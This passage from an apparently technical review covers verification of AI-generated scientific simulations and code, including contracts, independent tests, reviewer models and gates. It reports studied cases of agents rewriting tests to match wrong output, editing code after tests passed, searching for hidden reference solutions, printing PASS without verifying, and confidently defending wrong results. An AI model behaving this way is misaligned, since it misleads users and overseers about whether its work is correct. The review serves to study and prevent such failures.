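| All correctable errors | 0.826 | 0.864 | 0.664 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.792 |

For all three, the report was worse with the model's own contract but better once every correctable error was removed. The model had the same corrected contract in both versions, so the advantage came from having code make the comparison.

Generally accurate contracts did not prevent the damage. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate contracts of the seven models, but the reports still hurt its results more than those of most other models. A single wrong item in a contract can be enough to spoil a correct file. When a file and an unconfirmed contract disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but comparing them cannot show which. Asking the user about the disagreement is safer than letting the model edit the file to match the contract.

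### False summits

A user can settle such a question only by knowing the right answer. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a researcher trained in electrical engineering, and new to both MOOSE and the physics, who relied on language models to simulate graphene growing on copper foil in a hot tube of flowing gas. Asking for the whole simulation at once never produced one that converged. Building it in six stages with GPT and Claude worked, but some intermediate versions were wrong in ways the researcher could not see.

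Chiang and He call a simulation a false summit if it converges and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics. One example was a simulation of gas containing methane, from which graphene grows. The gas expands as it heats, so its density ρ falls to about a quarter of its initial value. The term for methane carried by the flow should be ∇·(ρuY), where u is the gas's velocity and Y is methane's share of its mass. Both models left out the density and used ∇·(uY). When Y is uniform, the correct term is zero in steady flow, but the incorrect one equals Y∇·u, which is not zero where the gas expands. The simulation therefore showed methane disappearing near the foil, as it would if graphene were growing there.

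The errors in the second example were harder to detect. Claude left out a factor that slows growth as the foil fills up, and a later version inverted the formula for gas density. The simulated foil was almost completely covered within half a second, about 200 times too fast. The simulation still conserved mass almost to the limit of the computer's precision. When the researcher questioned the speed, Claude defended it in three successive answers with increasingly detailed arguments about reaction rates.

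In the paper, "silent drift" means a wrong value or assumption that passes from one stage to the next. GPT set the gas's inlet velocity to 14.6 meters per second instead of 3.45. The check at that stage covered the flow pattern but not the absolute speed, and the error persisted through 13 more prompts. A short calculation from the flow rate, pressure, temperature and tube width would have exposed it.

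The researcher sorted the failures into eight categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Geometry or coordinates | The copper foil is missing |
| Missing physics | Nothing slows growth as the foil fills up |
| Unsuitable software component | The transport object does not accept a density |
| Wrong form of equation | Methane transport ignores density |
| Units or parameters | The inlet velocity is four times too high |
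| Numerical stability | Graphene covers more than 100% of the foil |
| Links between parts of the model | The reaction uses the inlet concentration instead of the local one |
| Confident misvalidation | The model defends a wrong result with plausible physics |

A rejected density produces an error message, and even a newcomer can see that coverage can't exceed 100%. Spotting the errors in most of the other examples requires either some knowledge of the physics or a test chosen in advance. Chiang and He recommend two such tests for their problem. With the surface reactions switched off, methane should vary by no more than 0.01% between the inlet and the outlet. The time the foil takes to fill should roughly match an estimate from published reaction rates, regardless of any explanation the model generates for a discrepancy.

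This is one researcher's experience with one application, and the same person made and classified the judgments, so it cannot be used to estimate how common each failure is. It does show that asking a model to defend its result is a poor test. User confirmation also has limits, because a newcomer who does not know about the missing factor would approve a specification that omits it.

### Where a specification can come from

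Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can ultimately judge whether the contract a gate uses is right. Developers can still make that judgment easier and reduce how often users have to make it.

**Forms.** A form requires the user to state each part of the problem. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides a computational task into nine parts that could serve as the form's fields: objective, geometry, governing physics, material properties, boundary conditions, initial conditions, numerical settings, outputs and software settings. Code can reject an empty field, but it can't reject a wrong value that looks plausible.

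For a recurring task, an expert can write a template that contains the equations and leaves only the values to the user. The graphene template would include the factor that slows growth, so a newcomer would not need to know about it. Chiang and He's researcher did something similar by turning published findings into direct instructions, such as the correct transport equation. This cut the prompts needed for the last stage from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude. But the instructions did not include the slowing factor, and Claude was following them when it failed on the speed of growth.

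Experts make mistakes too. Song and colleagues had to correct the signs of 38 reaction terms in 34 of their 220 reference files, so a template needs testing like any other code.

**Questions to the user.** A model can ask the user about details missing from a request instead of guessing them. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a language model that was asked to model a cube under compression and immediately wrote a 193-line script for a 10-millimeter steel cube, although the request gave neither the size nor the material. Their system instead checks the request against a list, asks about the gaps and starts work only after the engineer approves the specification. In 16 of 18 test runs, its result was within 10% of the published answer. However, another language model played the engineer, and the success rate covers the whole system, so it does not show how much the questions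 helped.

Models often fail to ask the right questions. Somasekharan and colleagues gave five models 1,142 requests with missing or contradictory information and had another model play the user. GPT-5.2, the best at finding missing information, fully resolved an average of 52.7% of cases through conversation across four fields. In fluid mechanics, the best result was 29.8%. Models also filled in missing details or removed contradictions without telling the user, who then had no chance to notice a wrong guess. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with the right specification in 31.5% of the contradictory requests about partial differential equations, but never by raising the contradiction. These figures are rough because the language model that scored the conversations agreed with a human rater on only about 71% of cases when judging this kind of success. Newer models may do better.

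*AI CFD Scientist* (2026), a system for fluid dynamics, rewrites incomplete requests automatically, but a person must confirm that the new version still reflects the scientific intent. Checking this by reading a list of equations is demanding. Lahiri describes a programming alternative, TiCoder, which shows the user small examples of input and output to mark as right or wrong. It picks examples on which the model's candidate programs differ. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of cases in which they correctly judged whether AI-written code was right rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

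**Independent extraction.** Two models, or a model and a person, can each turn the request into a contract without seeing the other's version or the input file. A model that sees the file may copy its mistakes into the contract. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models written requirements and 903 faulty C programs without telling them that the programs were faulty. Only about a quarter of the attempts produced a specification that matched the requirement. Among the specifications that wrongly accepted a faulty program, 111 followed the program's behavior and 74 were too weak to expose the fault.

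Having the models analyze the requirement before they received the code barely helped, raising successes from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. This may be because they still had the code when they wrote the final specification. The problems came from programming contests, and the automatic test that sorted the results agreed only moderately with human judgments, so the proportions may differ for simulations.

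Independent extraction also makes it easier to decide what to ask the user. Suppose two models interpret "open to the room" in the original request, where the rod had no electric heating. One writes heat loss to the air into its contract, and the other writes perfect insulation. The program can run both versions and ask whether the right end should be at 60 °C, cooler than the heater, or at 100 °C, as hot as the heater. A user can answer that without knowing what a boundary condition is. If both models make the same mistake, though, their contracts will agree and the program won't ask the question.

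## Who should write the check

Any check, like a second contract, can miss a mistake in the result if both contain the same mistake. Developers therefore have to choose who or what writes the check, as well as what it examines.

### Degrees of independence

A check is independent of a result if a mistake in the result does not make the same mistake in the check any more likely. If A is the event that a program contains a certain mistake and B is the event that its check relies on the same mistake, independence means

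P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

Suppose a model misreads one boundary condition in ten, and so does the author of the check. If their misreadings are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If the same ambiguous requests mislead both, both can be wrong in as many as 10% of cases, and at 10% the check catches none of the model's misreadings.

How independent a check is depends largely on what its writer has in common with whoever produced the result. Suppose a model wrongly takes "open to the room" to mean perfectly insulated, and so calculates a temperature of 100 °C instead of 60 °C at the rod's right end.

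| Source of the check | What it may share with the result | Likely outcome for the rod |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same context | Training, the reading of the request and everything the model has written so far | The model expects 100 °C and accepts it |
| Same model, fresh context | Training and the wording of the request | The model may misread the phrase again, but has no earlier answer to defend |
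| Different model | The wording of the request and much of the training text | A different reading is more likely but not certain |
| Tests written by a person | The wording of the request and common human mistakes | The person may require the end to be cooler than the heater, which exposes the error |
| Deterministic reference, such as an exact formula | Only the assumptions that someone put into the reference | The formula gives 60 °C if it includes the heat loss |

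This order is only a rough guide. A person who copies a faulty program's output into a test reproduces the fault. A deterministic check can also depend on a model's reading of the task. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof-checking language Lean to test whether each step of an agent's workflow gets what it needs from earlier steps. The proof checker is exact, but language models translate ordinary-language instructions into the conditions it checks. A misread instruction would produce a valid proof about the wrong condition, just as the contract verifier for MOOSE files compared some correct files with faulty contracts.

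### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, the programs run side by side, and the majority output counts as correct. If two programs each failed independently once in 1,000 runs, both would fail in the same run only once in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible threat. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran a million more tests on every program, comparing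 the 241 results from each test with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest succeeded in more than 99% of the tests. Yet on some tests, eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, even at a rate of 1% each, the chance of eight failing together on at least one of the million tests would have been less than one in 5,000.

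Programs can fail together without any contact between their authors because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a randomly chosen program fails on input x with probability θ(x). Two programs written separately then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

chance of failing together = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose no program fails on 90% of inputs, and half of all programs fail on each of the other 10%. The average failure rate is 5%, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.25% of inputs. The true figure is 10% × 0.5², or 2.5%, which is ten times as high.

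*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) credits Eckhardt and Lee with showing theoretically that independence between program versions can't be assumed. It adds that programmers with similar training and reference materials tend to make the same misinterpretations, and that gaps or ambiguities in the specification are another important cause of shared errors. When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Language models probably have the same problem, since they learn from much of the same text.

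Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separate versions fail independently at very low failure rates. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites later work by Hatton that found useful gains in reliability even without independence. Some systems use a second version only to detect disagreement. In the Airbus A310, two programs control the wing's slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs stay too far apart.

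### Good programmers and good testers

Whoever writes the check needs skill as well as independence, because even an independent check is useless if it is too weak to expose the error. Hamdi and colleagues measured how well models write code and tests for it, using 17 finite element tasks such as calculating how a thin plate bends or how a solid vibrates. Fifteen models attempted each task five times, each time in a single response and without being able to run the code. Separately, each model wrote test code from descriptions of tests for the same tasks, also in five attempts.

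| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

The columns use different criteria, so Fable's 87.1% and 49.9% do not show that tests are harder to write than code. The rankings are more informative than the scores. Fable ranked first at writing programs but only in the middle at writing tests, while Luna ranked eleventh at programs and third at tests. A developer who chose Fable to write the tests because it wrote the best programs would have done much worse than one who chose Astra.

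A model could also do well at one skill and fail at the other on the same task. In the plate-bending task with all the supporting code supplied, Fable wrote a correct program every time but not one successful test. Astra never wrote correct shape functions, the formulas for how a plate's deflection varies inside an element, for a plate element called the Specht triangle, but every test it wrote for them succeeded. A tester can check a simple property of the right formulas without being able to derive them. However, the tests only had to reject a few faulty programs prepared in advance, so a successful test might still miss other mistakes.

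As with the radar programs, some tasks were much harder than others. Fourteen of the 15 models solved one mesh-generation task on every attempt, but the 15 models solved the Specht task in only four of 75 attempts. Even models from different companies therefore tend to fail on the same tasks. Fable failed in 12.9% of its attempts and Astra in 17.6%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail 2.3% of the time. An estimate based on each model's success rate on each task is 6.6%, nearly three times as high. This estimate is rough because each model had only five attempts per task, and two programs that fail do not always give the same wrong answer.

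### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Hamdi and colleagues also let six of the models run and revise their code before submitting it. They used two harnesses. SimpleAgent, which they wrote, lets a model run Python code or submit its answer. OpenHands is a general-purpose harness that also offers a command line, file editing and web browsing.

They scored the results in two ways. Pass@3 is the estimated probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass^3 is the estimated probability that all three do. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, then

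Pass@3 = 1 − C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3)

Pass^3 = C(c, 3) / C(n, 3),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The final scores are averages over the 17 tasks.

Suppose three of five attempts succeed, a success rate of 60%. There are ten ways to choose three attempts from the five. Only two attempts failed, so every group of three contains at least one success, and Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten groups contains only successes, so Pass^3 is 10%.

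Claude Opus 5 in SimpleAgent scored 96.5% on Pass@3 but 77.1% on Pass^3. No combination of model and harness exceeded 78.8% on Pass^3. Running the code helped most models, but it did not always raise both scores. For Luna, SimpleAgent raised Pass@3 from 70.6% to 80.6% but left Pass^3 almost unchanged, from 38.8% to 38.2%.

A high Pass@3 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three programs is correct. That requires a good check, which the program's author may not be able to write. Pass^3 is closer to what matters in routine use, where the program runs once per request and the user expects that run to be right.

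### How wrong code passes its own tests

In 249 of the agent runs, the model submitted an incorrect program. Hamdi and colleagues examined how the agents had tested these programs. The agents had done some testing in every case, and the weaknesses in that testing fell into six categories, with some runs belonging to more than one.

| Weakness | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few conditions tested | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration solver only on a regular cube, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
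| Only general consistency checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on properties such as the symmetry of a matrix, and its solver also failed on a distorted mesh |
| Test shares an assumption or error with the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in both the program and the expected results |
| Test changed to fit a wrong result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
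| Code changed after testing | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a formula after its tests had passed, and the new version gave an impossible negative value |
| Test too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

The two most common weaknesses were that the agent tried a narrow set of cases and that it checked only properties that many wrong programs also have. They occurred together in 137 runs. These weaknesses have little to do with independence, so a separate author would help only by writing better tests.

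Independence matters for the tests that shared an error with the code. Running such a test more often, or on more inputs, doesn't help if its expected results come from the same misunderstanding. Shared errors affected 16 of Kimi K3's 37 failed submissions but only 11 of Luna's 68.

Ordinary code can prevent some of the other weaknesses. Fourteen of the 15 cases of untested changes came from SimpleAgent, which allowed a submission if the latest execution finished without an error. It didn't check that the submitted code was the code that had just run. Comparing the two would catch untested changes. A harness can also stop an agent from editing the tests that decide whether its work is acceptable.

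Agents should not be able to read the answers either. In preliminary runs, OpenHands agents tried to find the reference solutions outside the task's folder, so the team isolated the agents from those files. The agents still had internet access, and some downloaded material from the benchmark's public repository, which held tasks from an earlier version.

The percentages in the table come from model reviewers. Three models classified each run, and GPT-6 Astra made the final decision in the 145 of 249 cases where they disagreed. The team based the categories on its own reading of more than 20 runs. The classifications cover only failed submissions, so the percentages don't show how often agents used the same weak tests on programs that happened to be correct.

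### A separate tester

These failures led Hamdi and colleagues to try having a second agent write the tests. The coder writes the program and can run it up to three times before passing a version to the tester. The tester writes its tests from the same task description. It can run the program, but it sees neither the source code nor the coder's conversation, so it cannot copy the coder's reasoning into its tests.

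The tester reruns its tests on each new version, although it may rewrite or remove them. The coder receives written feedback and the names of the failed tests, but not the test files, which makes it harder to write code that satisfies only those tests. The program is submitted when the tester approves it and every remaining test passes.

In one run, for example, Fable was the coder and wrote a program for a rubber-like material that can stretch a long way. The program matched the exact solution for a uniform stretch to within about 10⁻¹¹. Astra then tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one part of the calculation, which left four failures. Astra next moved the whole boundary by the same amount, which should have moved the interior by that amount too, but an interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. The third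 version passed all 27 tests and the benchmark's own evaluation. The original comparison, with a uniform stretch, was too simple to expose either mistake.

With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass^3 was 88.8%, the best results in the study. With the roles reversed, Pass^3 was 84.7%. Single responses without execution had Pass^3 scores of 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable.

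The experiment does not show why the scores rose. Astra and Fable never worked alone in SimpleAgent, so the pairs' scores can only be compared with those for single responses, in which the models could not run their code. Being able to run code in SimpleAgent raised Claude Opus 5's Pass^3 from 65.9% to 77.1% without a second agent. Some of the improvement for Astra and Fable may have the same cause. The pairs also had two models' knowledge, a growing set of tests and more rounds of revision.

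Separating these effects would take at least two more experiments. One would run each model alone in SimpleAgent with the same budget. The other would use the same model as both coder and tester, in separate conversations, to test whether a fresh context is enough or a different model is needed. Hamdi and colleagues call their test exploratory and recommend comparing single agents with pairs that use the same amount of computation.

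The testers approved a program in all 170 runs, but 16 of these programs were still wrong. No run ended with a report of failure, so a user would have received 16 wrong programs with no warning.

Fifteen of the 16 came from two tasks, the Specht shape functions and a plate-bending task that required the coder to write those functions too. When the plate-bending task supplied the functions, both pairs succeeded every time. Using two different models didn't remove the errors on the hardest material. With Fable as coder and Astra as tester, all five runs of the plate-bending task without supplied functions failed, and Astra approved all five programs.

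As testers, Astra and Fable each approved four wrong versions of the Specht functions in five runs. When each model had earlier written tests for those functions from a description, every test succeeded. That description stated which behavior to test, and the faulty programs were prepared in advance. The testers in the pairs had to decide what to test, and they faced real mistakes. A model's score at writing prescribed tests is therefore a poor guide to whether it will catch another model's errors.

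### A reviewer that looks at pictures

A model can also review a finished result instead of writing tests, as the reviewer in DeMARS does. The reviewer in *AI CFD Scientist*, a fluid dynamics system, examines images of the flow.

After a simulation finishes, a model selects the quantities to plot, and a script draws them. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, first checks that the images are readable. In a second call, it looks for the expected flow features and compares the images with the request. It then returns a decision to approve the result, make a revision or start a new run. The whole system uses GPT-5.5, so any independence in the check comes from the images, which contain information that the solver's log does not.

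In one study, the system compared turbulence models by simulating flow over a step. Behind the step, the flow separates from the wall and later reattaches. The script that measured the distance to the reattachment point returned small negative values, and the value was identical for three of the four models. The reviewer flagged the measurement, and the system did not rank the models. Ordinary code could also have rejected a negative distance, but only if someone had thought to write that check.

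*AI CFD Scientist* reports that the reviewer caught 7 of 21 silent failures in the system's own production runs, all of which had passed the solver-level checks. The paper doesn't explain how its developers identified the failures, and its wording leaves some doubt about whether 21 is the number of failures or the number of runs examined.

The developers then planted failures in four simulations that the reviewer had approved. They altered each in four ways, which gave 16 faulty cases, and included the four originals.

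| Case | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Requested output deleted | 4 of 4 |
| Request changed to demand a value the result could not match | 4 of 4 |
| Output data replaced with zeros | 4 of 4 |
| Run cut short before the flow settled | 2 of 4 |
| Unaltered original | 4 of 4 |

The reviewer detected 14 of the 16 planted failures, but it also rejected all four correct cases. The only two cases it approved were faulty. In this test, a gate that rejected everything would have caught all 16 failures and made the same four false rejections.

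The developers explain that the request in the unaltered cases mentioned an output, such as a spectrum, that the shortened test procedure never drew. They expect fewer false alarms in production, where the system draws more figures. But if the requests in the altered cases had the same problem, some of the 14 detections may have been unrelated to the planted failures. Code could also find several of these failures without a model, by checking whether a file exists or contains only zeros.

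The two missed failures were runs cut short, with the planned end time edited to match. The images looked complete, and the instructions did not include checking whether the flow had enough time to settle. The developers recommend that, before the reviewer sees the results, code should check whether they have stopped changing.

### A stricter review of translated code

In *More with Less* (Shen, Xu and Zhang, 2026), a model reviews work that has already passed an automatic gate. Using two harnesses, three language models translated 30 programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, which are three ways of writing code for parallel processors. The gate accepted a translation if it compiled, ran without returning an error code and did not print the word FAIL.

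A reviewer, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then examined the original program and the output of each translation for signs that the translation had not really done the computation. The automatic gate had accepted about 700 of the 999 translations, or 70.1%. The reviewer rejected 117 of those, which is 16.7% of the accepted translations and 11.7% of all translations.

The largest group of rejections, 31, were placeholder programs, one of which only filled its output with zeros. Another 28 had numerical errors, and 25 were translations that skipped their own verification. One of those 25 printed PASS even though the code that compared its results with a reference had been removed. The automatic gate relied on text printed by the program under test, so a faulty program could pass by reporting success or by not reporting failure. Keeping the comparison outside the translated program would prevent this.

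DeepSeek V4 Flash was also one of the three translators, so its reviews can be checked for leniency toward its own work. The published counts imply that it rejected about 24% of its own accepted translations and 13% of the other models'. These rates show no sign of favoritism, although its translations may have been worse. The counts don't include errors that it made as a translator and then overlooked as a reviewer. Some of the 117 rejections may also be wrong, since they are the reviewer's own verdicts.

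### A high score on known errors

The best result for a model reviewer comes from economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) had AI generate 1,000 papers on the effects of public policies, far more than people could check by hand. To test whether models could check them, they drew up a list of error types and used it to build a benchmark, CRED. The benchmark measures recall, which is the same as the detection rate.

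In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% of the errors in papers that each contained a single known error. The best models had found about five in six in February, and fewer than one in three about a year and a half earlier. Recall was lower when a paper contained several errors, which is a serious limitation for checking AI-generated work, since it may well contain more than one.

The reviewers' confidence scores were too unreliable to decide when a paper needed no human review. Shen and colleagues suggest using such scores to choose translations for a person to inspect, starting with the least certain. Their reviewer scored 79.3% of its judgments at 0.9 or higher. The CRED results are a reason to check a sample of the confident judgments too.

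### Why the rates are not comparable

These four figures, 33%, 87.5%, 16.7% and 99%, might look like a ranking of reviewers, but they measure different things.

| Test | Figure | Share of what | Origin of the errors | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI CFD Scientist*, production runs | 7 of 21 | Silent failures, as the paper counts them | Arose in use | Not reported |
| *AI CFD Scientist*, planted failures | 14 of 16 | Faulty cases | Planted | 4 of 4 |
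| Shen and colleagues | 117 of about 700 | Accepted translations, right or wrong | Arose in use | Unknown |
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | 99% | Known errors, one per paper | Known in advance | Measured with a different model |

The 16.7% figure for translated code is the share of translations the reviewer rejected (117 of 700), not the share of errors it detected. Most of the translations may have been correct. If all 117 rejections were justified, the reviewer detected every error if the accepted translations were all correct, but only half the errors if another 117 were wrong.

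The 99% detection rate has no matching false rejection rate. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured how many reported errors were genuine with an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. Their measurement therefore doesn't cover how many unfounded objections Codex 5.6 Sol raises, and the planted failures in fluid dynamics show how much that number can matter.

The reviewers also had different tasks and different evidence. A paper on public policy describes its data, method and conclusions, and a reviewer can check these against one another. An image of a flow gives a reviewer much less to check. Song and colleagues' five diffusion simulations all solved the wrong problem but still produced plausible pictures, so a reviewer that saw only the pictures would have had little evidence of the error.

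## Learning from failures and changing models

An error that gets past every test and reviewer can still be useful if someone eventually finds it. The developers can correct that one result, or they can add a lasting rule, test or piece of code so that the program catches the same error next time. Lim and colleagues call the second response maturation. For the metal rod, one cycle might go like this:

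1. A user notices that the rod is at 100 °C from end to end.
2. The developers trace this to an input file with no condition for the right end.
3. They write a check that rejects any file that leaves a boundary without a condition.
4. They rerun older cases. The check rejects a correct file for a rod with an insulated end, because MOOSE treats a boundary as insulated if the file doesn't mention it. The developers narrow the check to boundaries where the specification calls for heat loss.
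5. Someone who did not write the change approves it.
6. The program gets a new version number, so that users can tell which results came before the change and developers can undo it.

Without the fourth step, the program would have raised a false alarm instead of failing silently. Lim and colleagues warn that a rule drawn from experience can be incomplete or too general, and they want every such rule to stay testable and reversible.

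### How DeMARS matured

Early versions of DeMARS, the program for disordered crystals, needed frequent human inspection. A person who spotted a problem could often start the repair with a brief remark. The orchestrating agent, a language model running in Claude Code, then traced the cause and wrote the new instruction, diagnostic or code. Over more than 800 crystal files, the general engine began to routinely handle some structures that had at first needed custom construction.

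Reviewer agents could report a failure but could not change the program to fix it. The orchestrating agent made changes only between production runs, so it could not edit a gate during a run to make a failing result pass, as some coding agents did with their own tests. People had to approve substantive changes to the doctrines, the written principles that guide the agents. A small edit to a gate's code can matter just as much as a change to a doctrine, so it should need the same approval.

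The pace of improvement depended on fast computation. A machine-learning potential let DeMARS build and compare many candidate structures quickly, which exposed many failures. A program would improve far more slowly if each run took a week on a supercomputer.

### A gate that rejected a correct crystal

One of those failures was in the connectivity gate, which allowed only one expected number of neighbors per element. The crystal, [(CH3)2NH2]2K[Fe(CN)6], contains carbon both in cyanide groups, where each carbon atom bonds to one nitrogen atom, and in methyl groups, where each carbon has four neighbors, so a single number could not fit both. The gate also treated the cyanide nitrogens as centers with neighbors of their own, although they belong to groups attached to the iron. It reported 160 defects in a chemically correct structure.

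Lim and colleagues revised the gate so that the expected connectivity depends on chemical role instead of element, and it now reports no connectivity defects in this crystal. That confirms the false alarms are gone, but a disabled gate would also report no defects. Tests with broken cyanide and methyl groups are needed to show that the revised gate still catches them.

A cruder repair would have let any carbon atom have between one and four neighbors. That would have stopped the false alarms, but the gate would then have accepted a methyl group that had lost a hydrogen atom during construction. Setting the expected number of neighbors by role avoids this as long as the code takes each atom's role from the original file. If it inferred the role from the finished structure, a damaged methyl carbon could pass as another kind of carbon.

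The harm from loosening a gate is easy to overlook because users see the false alarms disappear but don't see the errors that get through. Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 results, 100 of them wrong. Users would notice the gate flagging fewer of the 900 correct results, but not that it was accepting more of the 100 wrong ones.

| | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Correct results delivered | Wrong results delivered |
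|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before loosening | 90% | 30% | 630 | 10 |
| After loosening | 60% | 0% | 900 | 40 |

Users would probably welcome the change, since they get 270 more correct results. They also get four times as many silent failures.

### Cases to keep for every gate

The safeguard is to store two sets of cases with each gate, one known to be right and one deliberately faulty, and to rerun both whenever anyone edits the gate. For the connectivity gate, the first set would include the cyanide crystal, and the second would include copies of it missing a nitrogen from a cyanide group or a hydrogen from a methyl group. Song and colleagues tested their verifier for MOOSE files on both kinds of case.

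Real failures belong in the faulty set too, because gates tend to catch planted faults more easily than real ones. The seven structures that DeMARS got wrong in its test on 100 files would be good candidates, particularly the six whose diffraction patterns looked about right.

Even with these sets, someone has to decide whether an alarm was caused by a fault in the result or in the gate. In *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues describe a case where an agent misjudged this. The project, HelixForge, inserts known mutations into DNA sequencing data. An audit reported an imbalance between the two DNA strands that came only from the way the audit sampled the data. The agent changed the program, which was not at fault.

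A third set should stay out of development. Rules developed on 800 crystals will fit those 800 well, so only new crystals can show whether the rules generalize. Lim and colleagues held back their 100 test files for this reason, and published the catalog numbers of the development files so that others can check for overlap. Once the developers study the seven failures in the test set and write rules for them, those 100 files become development cases, and the next version needs a new sample.

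### Turning repeated decisions into code

As a workflow matures, developers can also move decisions from the model into code. If the model keeps making the same choice for the same reason, they can write that reason as a rule in the code. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes three stages for automating IT operations. At first, agents reason through the task, using 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per run. A hybrid version then calls the model only for interpretation or classification, using 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The final version is ordinary code and uses no tokens.

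Not every task can be turned entirely into code. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) built workflows from records of successful runs and tested them on new instances of the same requests. One family of tasks became entirely code, while the others kept a small number of bounded decisions. *TraceCompiler* (2026) fixes the order of two steps only if a value used in the second provably came from the first and could not have come from anywhere else. It leaves open choices to the model, and in one case study it refused to compile at all.

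Past runs can mislead a compiler of this kind. If the first twenty people to ask about the rod all had it in still air, the rate of heat loss would look like a constant, and the resulting code would be wrong for a rod cooled by a fan. A silent failure recorded as a success would also become a permanent part of the code.

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, a system from the same research group as DeMARS. Paimon calculates how fast lithium ions move through a battery's liquid electrolyte. Its written procedure says to extend the simulation if a straight-line fit has an R² below 0.97, which happened in seven of 30 complete runs. The model extended the simulation in three of the seven and reported the unconverged value with a warning in another three. In the last, it gave no warning, so the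 failure was silent. Park and colleagues suggest tightening the instructions, but code could probably make this decision every time, since it only requires comparing a number with 0.97.

### Programs that collect skills

Other systems store what worked and reuse it, and their evidence that this makes them more reliable is thinner than their headline numbers suggest.

Paimon has the most direct test. It keeps records of successful runs and can give the model a similar one as an example. Park and colleagues measured the effect over 300 runs per configuration, using precomputed results in place of the expensive simulations. They took the examples from solvents other than the one under test, so the model could not copy an answer. At low reasoning effort, the success rate was 68.3% without the records and 74.7% with them. A rough 95% interval for that gain runs from −1 to 14 points, so chance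 could explain it. Raising the reasoning effort to medium brought success to 90.0%.

*CASCADE* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger improvement. On 116 tasks in materials science and chemistry, the system succeeded 93.3% of the time with GPT-5, compared with 35.4% for a version that wrote and ran its code only once. But the system's memory was off for this test, so the improvement came from searching and debugging within each task. A simpler system that could also search the web and debug its code reached 89.7%.

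The evidence for CASCADE's memory is a single demonstration. A researcher taught the system to calculate a battery voltage, and to make CoO2 by removing lithium from LiCoO2 instead of looking up a separate structure. In a later conversation, the system applied the lesson to four machine-learning potentials. CASCADE saves a solution when the user says they are satisfied, so it may save one with a silent failure that the user hasn't noticed.

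In *Harnessing AtomisticSkills for Agentic Atomistic Research*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) rely on people to write skills, which are written procedures with scripts and examples. Their library has more than 100. They test the underlying tools automatically, compare results with published values where they can, and propose turning frequently used skills into fixed code. In 500 papers from one materials journal, the library covered an average of 56.2% of the computational skills used. This percentage doesn't measure how often the library's skills give the right answer. Deng and colleagues still consider human supervision critical for complex work lasting several days.

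*SimSkill* (2026), a traffic simulation agent, went from 5 skills to 150 in about 80 hours of learning on its own. The condition for keeping a skill is more informative than this count, which doesn't measure the error rate. *EvoSim* (2026) keeps a correction as a procedure only after applying it has produced the expected effect. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) finds the evidence strongest for methods that, like EvoSim's, change an identifiable part of the program and check the change. It notes that CASCADE adds skills without revising old ones.

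### A new model is a new version

A program's behavior may also change when a new model takes over its decisions, even if the code around the model stays the same. Developers should therefore treat the switch as a software change and retest.

A new model can have a better average score and still fail cases that the old model got right. If the old model gets 80 of 100 stored cases right and the new one gets 88, the new model may have fixed 14 cases and broken 6, leaving anyone who relied on those 6 worse off. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such losses where models judge whether a document answers a search query. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 lost 22.6% of the previously correct judgments. The loss also depended on the prompt. An upgrade of Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another that made the model follow a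 rigid multi-step rubric.

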